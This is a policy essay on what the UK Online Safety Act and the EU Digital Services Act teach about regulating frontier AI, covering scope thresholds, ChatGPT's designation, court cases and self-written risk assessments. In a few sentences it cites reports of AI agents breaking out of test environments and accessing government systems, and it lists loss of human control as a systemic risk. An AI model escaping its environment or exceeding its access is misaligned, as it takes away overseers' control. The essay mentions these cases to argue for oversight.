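# What implementing online platform safety regulation teaches about regulating frontier AI

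## The UK and EU platform laws and the frontier AI rules they are compared with

The Online Safety Act (OSA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA) are the main laws on online platform safety in the United Kingdom and the European Union. The EU adopted the DSA in 2022, and the UK Parliament passed the OSA in 2023. Both require companies that run social networks, search engines and similar services to assess and reduce the harm those services may cause, and a public authority can fine companies that fail to do so. Regulation of frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, is newer. The EU has rules for them in its AI Act of 2024, but the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules only since August 2026. The UK has no law dedicated to them. Platform regulation is the obvious place to look for lessons because it is older and uses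 many of the same tools: companies' assessments of their own risks, codes of practice, and fines that rise with revenue.

### The Online Safety Act

The OSA applies mainly to search services and to user-to-user services, where people post content or interact with one another. User-to-user services include social networks, forums, dating apps, messaging apps and online games. Small services are not exempt. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Act and has estimated that it may cover more than 100,000 providers, according to *OSA vs DSA*, a comparison of the two regimes by the law firm Bristows.

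Every provider starts by assessing the risk that its users will encounter illegal content. The UK government's *Online Safety Act* explainer lists the kinds that matter most, including terrorism, child sexual abuse, fraud and the encouragement of suicide. The provider must then run systems that reduce those risks and remove illegal content when it appears. If children are likely to use the service, the provider must carry out a second assessment and meet stricter duties. It must prevent children from encountering pornography or material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and give them age-appropriate protection from content such as bullying and dangerous stunts. A small number of services with many users have further duties, such as annual transparency reporting.

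MediaLaws' *Platform responsibility under the DSA and the OSA* (2026), an analysis by two lawyers, describes liability under the OSA as liability for failures of process. Missing an illegal post is not in itself a breach. A dispute will usually be about whether the company's risk assessment was "suitable and sufficient", with individual posts serving as evidence of what its systems missed. This makes the OSA more relevant to AI than its subject matter suggests, because a regulator of frontier models would also spend most of its time judging procedures, often before any harm has been identified.

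Ofcom turns the broad duties into codes of practice. According to Ofcom's *New rules for online services*, a company that adopts all the measures relevant to it meets its duties, though it may choose other measures. Ofcom can also demand information, direct a company to take specific steps, and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Regulations that came into force on 8 October 2025 define "qualifying" revenue, according to HSF Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025). Senior managers can be prosecuted if they fail to ensure that the company answers Ofcom's information requests. In the most severe cases, Ofcom can ask a court for a business disruption measure, an order that cuts a service off from payments, advertising or access to UK users.

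### The Digital Services Act

The DSA covers a wider range of businesses and requires much less of most of them. MediaLaws describes its categories as concentric circles, with heavier obligations towards the centre. The outermost circle holds all online intermediaries, including networks that only carry data. Hosting services, such as cloud storage, come next and must let people report illegal content and give reasons when they remove something. Online platforms and marketplaces form the third circle and must also have a complaints system, label advertising and protect minors. Micro and small companies are exempt from most of the obligations added in this third circle.

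The Digital Services Act centres on very large online platforms and search engines, which are services the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. From four months after designation, such a service must assess its systemic risks every year, mitigate them, pay for an independent audit, and open data to vetted researchers. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Digital Services Act* (2024), national authorities supervise smaller services, while the Commission alone enforces the special duties on the very large ones.

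The Commission can demand documents, order access to algorithms and inspect premises. If it suspects a breach, it opens formal proceedings, which can end in binding commitments from the company or a non-compliance decision. The DSA sets no deadline for these proceedings. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or 1% for supplying false or incomplete information. Companies that delay complying face a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Suspending a service is a last resort and requires an order from a national court. The Commission took its first non-compliance decision in December 2025 and designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

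### The AI Act's rules for the most capable models

Much of the AI Act, which the European Commission dates to 1 August 2024, concerns particular uses of AI and has little to do with frontier models. The EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The part relevant to frontier models is a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, particularly its top tier, which covers models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

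Article 55 places four duties on the provider of such a model:

- It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.
- It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
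- It must keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the compute threshold or it becomes known that the model will.

The DSA and the AI Act define "systemic risk" differently. In the DSA it means a listed kind of social harm that arises from a very large service, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections. In the AI Act it means a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, AI that escapes human control, offensive hacking, manipulation of people, and "threats to fundamental rights". Of these,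 only manipulation and threats to fundamental rights would be familiar to a platform regulator.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories write a safety and security framework before release. A company that does not sign the Code has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

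These duties applied from 2 August 2025, but breaches could not be punished for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to a model for testing, require risk mitigation, and make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lays down the procedure. Access may extend to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and to everything the provider's own employees can reach. In urgent cases the Commission may keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. The Commission describes technical dialogue with the companies, rather than these powers, as the AI Office's "first tool of choice".

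The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine under the AI Act's model rules as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The DSA's maximum is 6%, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million under the AI Act's model rules and €1.2 billion under the DSA. The OSA's 10% cannot be compared directly with either percentage because it applies to qualifying revenue, not total turnover. The AI Act's €15 million sets the maximum only for firms with turnover below €500 million, and the OSA's fixed sum of £18 million does so only for firms with qualifying revenue below £180 million.

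### The UK's missing statute, and a timeline

Nothing in UK law corresponds to Article 55. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, controls on internal deployment, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop.

The government's own position is unclear. In October it tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Yet on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter,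 2026), he fears that a law Britain passes alone could restrict its access to technology from overseas. The two positions are consistent if ministers want a power to inspect when they choose, without a standing duty on every developer. The clause belongs to a cyber security bill and would not amount to a frontier AI statute.

California and New York enacted laws in 2025 that require the largest frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

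| Date | Regime | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2022 | DSA | The law enters into force | European Commission |
| End of August 2023 | DSA | Extra duties begin for the first very large services | European Commission |
| 26 October 2023 | OSA | The Act becomes law | UK government |
| 17 February 2024 | DSA | The law applies to all services in scope | European Commission |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act | The law enters into force | European Commission |
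| 17 March 2025 | OSA | Ofcom can enforce the illegal content duties | UK government |
| 24 July 2025 | OSA | Deadline for the first children's risk assessments | UK government |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act | Duties begin for providers of new general-purpose models | European Commission |
| December 2025 | DSA | The Commission takes its first non-compliance decision | MediaLaws |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act | The Commission can enforce the model rules | European Commission |
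| August 2026 | DSA | The Commission designates ChatGPT | Peers |
| October 2026 | UK, no statute | The government tables a clause on inspecting AI companies | Smith |
| 6 December 2026 | UK, no statute | The business secretary rejects mandatory testing | Business Quarter |
| 2 August 2027 | AI Act | Providers of models released before August 2025 must comply | European Commission |

### How a model differs from a platform

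Online platforms cause harm while people are using them, as when someone posts a threat, a fraudster reaches thousands of buyers, or a recommendation algorithm keeps showing a child the same material. In each case, a user saw something and may report it. Because the harm is spread over many people, the size of the audience is a fair proxy for the danger, which is roughly the reasoning behind the DSA's threshold of 45 million users. Because the service is still running, a regulator that acts late can still protect future users by ordering a change to its design, even if that does not help those already harmed.

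A model can have dangerous capabilities before it has any users. If it can help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, it has that ability once it is trained, whether or not the company has released it. One capable misuser, or one thief who copies the weights, may be enough to cause serious harm, so the number of users is a poor measure of the risk. Companies also use their models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before its release in March 2023. The Commons committee reports that AI agents have already broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, and such incidents can happen without any customers. Publishing a model's weights adds a further problem, because nobody can recall the copies.

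The AI Act deals with part of this. Article 55 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*) requires companies to assess risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. But the obligations apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. The Commission interprets "place on the market" to include internal use that is essential to a product or service for others or that affects people's rights in the EU. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, considers it uncertain whether internally deployed general-purpose models are covered, and points out that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company that kept its best model for its own research might therefore have very few obligations under the Act.

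The contrast is only partial. The OSA's risk assessments are also forward-looking and cover a service's design as well as past harm. A chatbot with tens of millions of users can hurt people in the same gradual, visible way as a social network, so one product can need both kinds of oversight.

### Template or warning

The European Union modelled its rules for frontier models closely on the DSA. Both laws have a top tier with extra duties, an obligation to assess and mitigate "systemic" risk, central supervision by the Commission, preliminary findings to which the company may reply before any fine, and penalties tied to turnover. A good argument for this design is that legislators cannot write technical rules for a product that will have changed before the rules take effect. Instead, they write a broad duty, leave the company to work out the risks, and fill in the detail through a code.

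The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. The Commission describes its DSA powers as inspired by its competition law powers, so the EU may have used its standard procedure for large firms in both laws. The AI Act's drafters also could not have been copying a proven success, because the first non-compliance decision under the DSA came more than a year after the AI Act entered into force.

Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition, which represents UK start-ups and so has an interest in lighter rules, takes the opposite view. Shortly before the OSA became law, Hallas's *AI rules cannot mimic the chaos of trying to legislate away online harm* compared it to the Dangerous Dogs Act, a British byword for well-meant but badly made law. Hallas argued that a bill about "online safety" attracts every internet-related grievance, from ticket touting to edited photographs, and that a bill about "AI"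 would do the same. Hallas also complained that politicians had denied obvious trade-offs, such as the one between encryption and detecting abuse, and that nobody had said what success for Ofcom would look like. According to Hallas, an earlier UK code on children's data had changed big companies' policies, confused small companies and gone largely unenforced.

The prediction that the law would not be enforced has not come true. Ofcom has fined companies, and the largest fines of the OSA's first year all concerned age checks. The complaint about scope applies less to Article 55, which covers a narrow class of models, although "threats to fundamental rights" could be interpreted broadly. The point about definitions has held up better, since three years later the first item on the Commons committee's list is still the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks.

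Neither view, taken as a whole, is much help to someone drafting a law, because each regime combines separate mechanisms, and some may transfer to frontier AI even if others do not. The drafter can ask four questions about each mechanism.

1. **Can compliance be observed from outside?** A journalist can open an adult site and see whether it checks ages. Nobody can tell by looking at a chatbot whether its maker tested it properly before release, so an AI rule may depend on access that a platform rule can do without.
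2. **Does harm appear early enough to correct?** A yearly risk assessment suits a service that can repair this year's fault in next year's design. It suits stolen weights badly.
3. **Can the regulator reach the company?** A fine works on a firm that has revenue or assets within reach, or wants to keep its customers there. Reynolds's objection is that a developer abroad might prefer to withhold its newest model.
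4. **Can the rule keep pace with the product?** Ofcom waited almost 17 months after the OSA became law before it could enforce the first main duties, and the Commission needed three years from the DSA's entry into force to reach a non-compliance decision. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so a rule tied to one technique or one compute threshold may be obsolete by the time a regulator first applies it.

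## Deciding which services and models are covered

The DSA's top tier depends on how many users a service has, the AI Act's depends mainly on how many operations were used to train a model, and the OSA's scope depends mostly on what a service lets people do. All three tests leave out some AI products that look about as risky as the ones they cover.

### How a service enters the DSA's top tier

Online platforms and search engines must publish their average number of monthly active users in the EU at least every six months. Once the figure reaches 45 million, the Commission sends the company its provisional view that the service qualifies and informs the member state where the company is based. It considers any reply before issuing a designation decision. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company of that decision.

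The process can be quick. Amazon published the figure for its online store on 17 February 2023 and did not dispute that it met the test. The Commission designated the store 67 days later, on 25 April. The EU's General Court, which hears challenges to Commission decisions, gives this account in its judgment *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025).

The European Commission has now designated 28 services, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The Commission's list, updated on 6 November 2026, shows 416.6 million users for YouTube and 46.6 million for the games platform Roblox. Both are in the same tier, while a service with 44 million users is outside it. Most of the figures come from the companies, and the Commission reserves the right to question how they counted.

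### The court challenges

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own stock and also hosts other sellers. Only the hosting side counts as an online platform under the DSA. Zalando estimated from sales data that about 30 million people used that side, but the Commission counted all 83 million people who used the site. The General Court sided with the Commission in September 2025 because Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' listings, so the Commission could treat all of them as having done so (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation*, 2025). Zalando still reports separate figures of 74.5 million for retail and 26.8 million for third-party content, and only the retail figure is above the DSA's threshold for very large platforms.

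Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that online shops cannot cause "systemic" risk because, unlike banks, they are not interconnected, so the failure of one does not spread to others. The General Court replied that "systemic" refers to risks to society from a service that reaches a large part of the population. It dismissed the case in November 2025, holding that it could strike down this kind of legislative choice only if the choice was "manifestly inappropriate". A company that challenged the AI Act's compute threshold would probably face a similarly demanding test.

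Technius, which runs the pornography site Stripchat, continued its challenge to the site's 2023 designation even after the Commission ended that designation in May 2025. It argued that new user data showed the site should never have been in the top tier (Brandstätter, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*, 2025). The headnote in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) indicates that the court accepted that Technius still had an interest in a ruling. The court rejected the action on 14 October 2026 (Baldari, *Il Tribunale UE conferma*, 2026).

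None of this is final. Peers reports that Zalando and Amazon have appealed to the Court of Justice, and that challenges by Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos are pending. But suing has done little to delay the companies' duties. Amazon won a temporary delay to one duty, publishing information about its advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned it.

### The OSA's wide scope and its missing register

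Under the UK's Online Safety Act, no authority has to designate a service before the main duties apply. A user-to-user or search service is covered if it has a significant number of UK users, targets the UK, or poses a material risk of significant harm to people there. Each provider has to work out for itself whether its service is covered. The Act therefore covers many small providers.

Size matters only for an additional layer of duties. Regulations made in 2025 set three categories:

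- **Category 1** is for user-to-user services that recommend content to users and have more than 34 million UK users. The figure drops to 7 million if users can also forward or reshare other people's content.
- **Category 2A** is for general search services with more than 7 million UK users.
- **Category 2B** is for user-to-user services with direct messaging and more than 3 million UK users.

Services in all three categories must publish transparency reports. Category 1 services have the most additional duties, including letting adult users verify their identity and filter out unverified users.

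The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, asked the High Court to quash the Category 1 threshold because of that duty. Wikipedia depends on volunteers who correct one another's work, often under pseudonyms. Wikimedia feared that a vandal with a verified account could stop unverified editors from repairing the damage. The High Court dismissed the claim in August 2025, before Ofcom had decided whether Wikipedia was in Category 1. The judge added that ministers and Ofcom did not have permission to run the regime in a way that would seriously impede Wikipedia, and that ministers might have to change the regulations if the regime did so.

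Ofcom had planned to publish its register of categorised services in summer 2025 but held it back because of the case. It later set a new target of July 2026, almost three years after the Act became law. The additional duties depend on the register, so a dispute about an online encyclopaedia also delayed transparency reports from the largest social networks. In the EU, Zalando remained subject to the duties throughout its case, which lasted more than two years. A frontier AI law would do better to follow the EU and keep duties in force during a challenge, since a one-year delay could outlast the model in dispute.

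### Is size a good test?

The best-known objection to size thresholds in the UK is that they miss small forums that encourage suicide. During the OSA's passage, the House of Lords changed the bill so that ministers could put a small but dangerous service in Category 1 because of its features alone. Ministers instead followed Ofcom's advice and included a minimum number of users in every threshold, a decision that suicide prevention charities criticised. Small forums still have the basic duties, and Ofcom has fined small services under them. The objection applies more strongly to the DSA, because size is the only criterion for its top tier.

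The argument for a numerical threshold is that anyone can apply it. Before proposing the DSA, the Commission considered qualitative criteria, such as a platform's effect on society and the economy. It rejected them because it would have had to investigate each platform before designating it, which would have been slower and more expensive and created more legal uncertainty. Amazon argued in court that the extra work would have been reasonable for so few companies. The General Court answered that the work would have delayed the platforms' duties and used up resources the Commission needed for enforcement.

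The DSA's threshold can reasonably be defended, but user numbers are less straightforward than they seem. For the same website, Zalando arrived at 30 million users and the Commission at 83 million. A rule that counts poor records against the company settled the dispute, and a frontier AI law could borrow it. If a developer cannot show how much computing went into each of several related models, the regulator could attribute the total to each of them.

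### ChatGPT as a search engine

The difficulty with ChatGPT was deciding what kind of service it is. OpenAI publishes an EU user count for "ChatGPT search", its web search feature, but not for ChatGPT as a whole. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives 11.2 million users in October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025. Euronews (2025) reports 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025.

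OpenAI published that count in October 2025, and the Commission designated ChatGPT more than ten months later, on 31 August 2026. By then OpenAI was reporting 159.1 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now reports 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI must comply within four months of notification, by January 2027.

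ChatGPT search had far more than the 45 million users needed to meet the threshold, but the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* describes a continuing debate over whether an AI assistant could be a search engine at all. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that takes a query on any subject, searches more or less the whole web and returns results "in any format". The Commission, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, says ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine because it is a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts "including by searching the web".

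Designating ChatGPT as a search engine leaves open whether the DSA covers replies it gives without searching. A teenager might, for example, discuss self-harm with it for an hour without it ever consulting a website. The DSA requires OpenAI to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Mathias Vermeulen and Laureline Lemoine, two consultants who had argued since 2023 for treating ChatGPT as a search engine, think there is a case for calling the chat function a related system. They also note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions.

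There are good arguments for including the chat function. Users type into the same box whether or not ChatGPT searches, and a language model writes the answer either way. It would be odd to examine how the model summarises a web page about self-harm but ignore the answers it gives the same user without searching. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the Commission's investigative powers extend to related systems where applicable.

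Earlier designations suggest the opposite. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. According to PPC Land, the Commission designated WhatsApp because Channels, its broadcasting feature, had 51.7 million users. The Zalando ruling also gives the Commission only limited support, because OpenAI can count its search users separately. The most natural reading is probably that OpenAI must assess the chat function where it shares a model or an interface with search, while it remains open to dispute whether OpenAI must assess conversations with no connection to search. The Commission had not published its decision when it updated its list in November, and no court has ruled on the question.

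Even the broadest reading covers a service and not the model behind it. A model that OpenAI uses only internally has no search users to count. Anthropic's Claude, one of ChatGPT's main competitors, is not on the Commission's list. Coverage also depends on how an assistant reaches the public. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports that, according to a Commission source, the conclusion would have been different for an assistant built into a social network, as Grok is.

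### The chatbots that the OSA leaves out

Web search also determines whether the OSA covers some chatbots. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the Act covers chatbots that search the internet or let users share content, but not standalone chatbots that write their own replies without searching the live internet or letting users share those replies. The department acknowledges that two chatbots posing a similar risk can therefore come under different rules.

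The gap comes from the way the Act defines content. The lawyer Graham Smith points out in *Does the UK Online Safety Act regulate AI?* that a post counts as user content even if the user made it with an AI tool. A bot can also count as a user if it interacts with user content and the company running the service does not control it. So if someone generates an illegal image and posts it on a social network, the network has duties. If a company's own chatbot produces the same image for one person in private, the chatbot may be neither a user-to-user service nor a search service. Even when a chatbot is part of a regulated network, it is unclear whether its output triggers the safety duties, according to Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*.

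Parliament had warning of generative AI, since ChatGPT had been public for almost 11 months when the OSA became law. Yet whether the Act covered generative AI remained unclear long afterwards. The chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained that ministers and Ofcom had given the committee conflicting evidence on the question, according to Westminster Brief's *Online Safety*. The practical effect became clear in early 2026, when Ofcom could investigate X over sexualised images made with Grok but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

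The government promised to close the gap and gained the power to do so in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. While that Act was still a bill, the law firm CMS described the power as one to amend the OSA through secondary legislation, which is much quicker to pass than a new Act. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on which services the new rules should cover and what they should require. Its scope includes image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations before Parliament later that year.

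These plans would make providers assess and reduce the risk that their services produce illegal content. They would not deal with a chatbot that harms people through lawful conversation, for example by encouraging a lonely user to depend on it. They are also not aimed at the dangers specific to frontier models, such as a model escaping human control. But the power itself is worth copying because Parliament fixed the purpose and left the list of services to regulations, so ministers can respond to a new kind of product without waiting for another Act.

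### Counting users and counting computation

Frontier AI laws mostly cover models based on how many computing operations were used to train them, which avoids the problem of classifying services. California's SB 53, one of the two state laws of 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold.

| Regime | Threshold | Where the number comes from | Other ways in |
|---|---|---|---|
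| DSA top tier | 45 million monthly EU users | Mostly the company's own published count | None |
| OSA Category 1 | 34 million UK users, or 7 million with resharing, plus a recommender system | Ofcom, using information from companies | None |
| AI Act top tier | More than 10^25 training operations | The developer's notification | The Commission can designate a model on other criteria |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations | The developer | None unless the legislature changes the definition |

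Computation thresholds have a large advantage over user thresholds for frontier models because they can apply earlier. A developer plans how much computation it will use before training starts, so a regulator can know about a large model before anyone uses it, while users can be counted only after release. OpenAI's top-tier duties under the DSA will begin about 15 months after it first reported more than 45 million search users. That delay would be far too long for a danger that exists on the day training ends.

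A computation threshold is a weak test because it doesn't directly measure what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. These models are among the most capable in the world, but they fall below California's threshold.

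Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training a single model with more than 10^26 operations, so Anthropic may still be one even if its best model falls below that threshold. But it could legally release that model without a transparency report, because the law requires one at release only for new models above the threshold. California expected its definitions to become outdated, so SB 53 requires a state agency to review them every year from 2027, though only the legislature can change them.

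Kaplan's statement is less damaging to the AI Act. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may still be well above the Act's threshold of 10^25, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach justify it. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. This is close to the mix of presumption and qualitative criteria that Amazon wanted for the DSA. The EU's threshold will also become outdated eventually. If training became three times as efficient each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and would fall below the threshold soon after. Meanwhile, cheaper computing would push more unremarkable models above it.

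Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training computation have typically been too high. Outsiders had therefore been putting models on the wrong side of a legal threshold, and a regulator without access to a developer's records would make the same mistake. User numbers are easier to check, because other companies measure web traffic and app use.

The compute figure still gives early warning of a large model. The heavier duties could then depend on the model's tested capabilities, with a separate threshold based on a developer's revenue or research spending to catch firms that reach the frontier cheaply. This would bring back the case-by-case judgement that the Commission rejected for the DSA. But Amazon's argument is stronger here than it was for online shops, because only a few companies train frontier models and a mistake about one of them could be much more serious.

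## Risk assessments that companies write about themselves

Once a law covers a service or a model, the company's first task is usually to write down how its product could cause harm. Legislators give this job to companies because companies know their own products best and hold most of the relevant data. But a company also has incentives to conclude that its product is fairly safe and its existing precautions are enough. The largest platforms have now been through four yearly rounds of risk assessments under the DSA, and in 2026 the European Commission began to rule on the quality of those assessments.

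### How a DSA assessment works

Article 34 of the DSA requires a very large platform or search engine to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, operation or use of its service. According to CMPF, a research centre on media freedom at the European University Institute, the DSA never expressly defines "systemic risk". It lists four groups of risks instead:

1. the spread of illegal content;
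2. harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and media freedom;
3. harm to civic debate, elections and public security;
4. gender-based violence and harm to public health, well-being and minors.

The company first works out how each of these harms could arise on its service. A marketplace may focus mostly on dangerous goods, and a video app on what it recommends to teenagers. The company then considers how severe and likely each harm is, and whether its recommendation algorithms, moderation, advertising or use of data make the harm worse. It must also consider deliberate abuse, such as networks of fake accounts.

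Article 35 then requires the company to adopt mitigation measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective, and to take account of their effect on users' rights. It might change a feature's design, hire more moderators or label advertisements more clearly. The company repeats the assessment and mitigation every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks.

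Article 34 does not set a method for measuring these risks or a level that counts as too high. Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Click, Branch, Audit* that the provision also leaves open which rights to prioritise and which indicators could credibly show that a platform is infringing them. Two companies can therefore rate a risk "medium" and mean different things.

The company sends its report to the Commission and its national regulator. Within three months of receiving an independent audit, it must publish the assessment, its mitigation measures and the audit report, though it may remove confidential information. The first assessments were due around the end of August 2023, and most of the public versions appeared in late 2024. A delay of more than a year is tolerable for a social network that changes gradually, but a company would often have replaced a frontier AI model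 before the public could read about it.

### Ofcom's four steps

In the UK, Ofcom gives companies much more of the method. Its guidance on illegal content has four steps:

1. The provider looks up the kinds of illegal content it has to consider. Ofcom's original guidance listed 17, from terrorism to animal cruelty. Ofcom also publishes risk profiles, which link features such as livestreaming or anonymous accounts to the harms they tend to make worse.
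2. For each kind of content, the provider rates its own risk as negligible, low, medium or high, depending on how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. Every provider must use basic evidence such as user complaints. Ofcom expects large providers to add stronger evidence, such as product tests or outside research.
3. The provider chooses safety measures, puts them in place and records its decisions.
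4. It reports the results to senior managers and reviews the assessment at least once a year. It must also carry out a new assessment before any significant change to the service.

The children's risk assessment follows the same steps with a different list of harms.

Many of the measures in Ofcom's codes apply only to services that rate themselves as medium or high risk for a particular harm. This gives providers a reason to take the rating seriously, but also a reason to choose "low". To guard against this, Ofcom requires evidence that supports the rating, and it can demand the written record and challenge it.

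The public sees very little of this work. Only services in Categories 1 and 2A have to publish a summary of their findings, and that duty depends on the register that Ofcom delayed because of the Wikimedia case. A small forum may never have to show its assessment to anyone except Ofcom. Researchers studying how companies assess themselves have therefore had to rely mostly on the DSA reports.

### What researchers found in the reports

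In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) looked at what eight platforms (Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube) wrote about the European Parliament elections of June 2024 and what they then reported doing. They read the risk assessment reports the platforms released between August 2024 and January 2025, and sorted the platforms by how strongly the elections affected the risks and measures described.

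LinkedIn and Pinterest had the lowest risk ratings, and both wrote that their users do not come to them for politics. Snapchat, TikTok and X were in the middle. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, which also adopted the most mitigation measures, had the highest ratings because they have a very wide reach, allow political content and at the time accepted political advertising in the EU. These are sensible reasons for rating one platform above another, but they describe the service and do not give readers a figure to check the following year.

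Tessa and colleagues then analysed 1.58 billion records from a public database in which platforms must report their moderation decisions. The records cover the 97 days before the vote, the 38 days between the vote and the choice of the Commission's president, and the 105 days afterwards. If the election measures had changed moderation much, the records should differ around the vote, especially for the three platforms with the most measures. Tessa and colleagues found no significant change.

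That doesn't prove that the measures failed. A database of moderation decisions might not capture useful steps such as adding links to official voting information. The researchers also acknowledge that the database's structure may have hidden real adjustments, and earlier work found that platforms leave out many of its optional details. Still, the companies had described extra precautions to the regulator, and the largest public record of their moderation contains no clear trace of them. To provide better evidence, a company would have had to choose a metric before the election and publish the results from before and after. The DSA does not specifically require this.

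The methods may differ so much for legitimate reasons. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, summarise work by Michele Loi and two co-authors on a "convergence problem". Computer scientists, social scientists, lawyers and engineers can each model the same risk legitimately and reach incompatible results, and neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way to choose between them. For example, one team might measure election disinformation by counting false posts, another by counting views, and a third by whether anyone changed their mind.

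Sekwenz and colleagues have tried to reduce the problem with a decision tree for assessing harm to fundamental rights. Assessors use it to work through the parts of a platform, the people each part affects, the right at stake and the severity of the harm, and to keep a record of every judgement. The researchers developed it in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts, using invented users as test cases. A shared procedure would make assessments easier to compare. But the workshops could not show whether the tool makes assessments more accurate, because that would require real data from a platform.

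### Temu and the untested chargers

The Commission's decision against Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, is the clearest guide so far to what makes a DSA assessment inadequate. On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined the company €200 million. Its earlier fine of €120 million against X had concerned misleading verification badges, the advertising archive and data for researchers. The Temu decision concerned the risk assessment itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the 2024 assessment had three faults:

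- Temu relied on general information about online shopping and not on specific evidence about its own service.
- It seriously underestimated how often EU consumers were likely to come across illegal products.
- It did not properly assess how its design could spread those products, including its recommendation algorithms and a programme that rewards influencers for promoting goods.

To establish the second fault, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products from Temu as a mystery shopper. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high risks because they contained too much of a harmful chemical or had small parts that could come off and choke a child. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities also showed high failure rates.

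The testers selected particular product categories, so their results cannot show what share of all goods on Temu is illegal, but they show that Temu had missed a danger that anyone could find by buying a few chargers. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, had already published its own tests in February 2025. It found toys on Temu with up to 240 times the legal limit of phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*).

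Temu called the fine disproportionate. It told Jahangir that the decision concerned its first DSA assessment and did not reflect its current systems. This objection has some merit, because the company was writing a new kind of document for the first time, without an official method. However, the Commission also relied on an interim assessment from 2025, and a marketplace hardly needs official guidance to know that it should test some of the products on sale.

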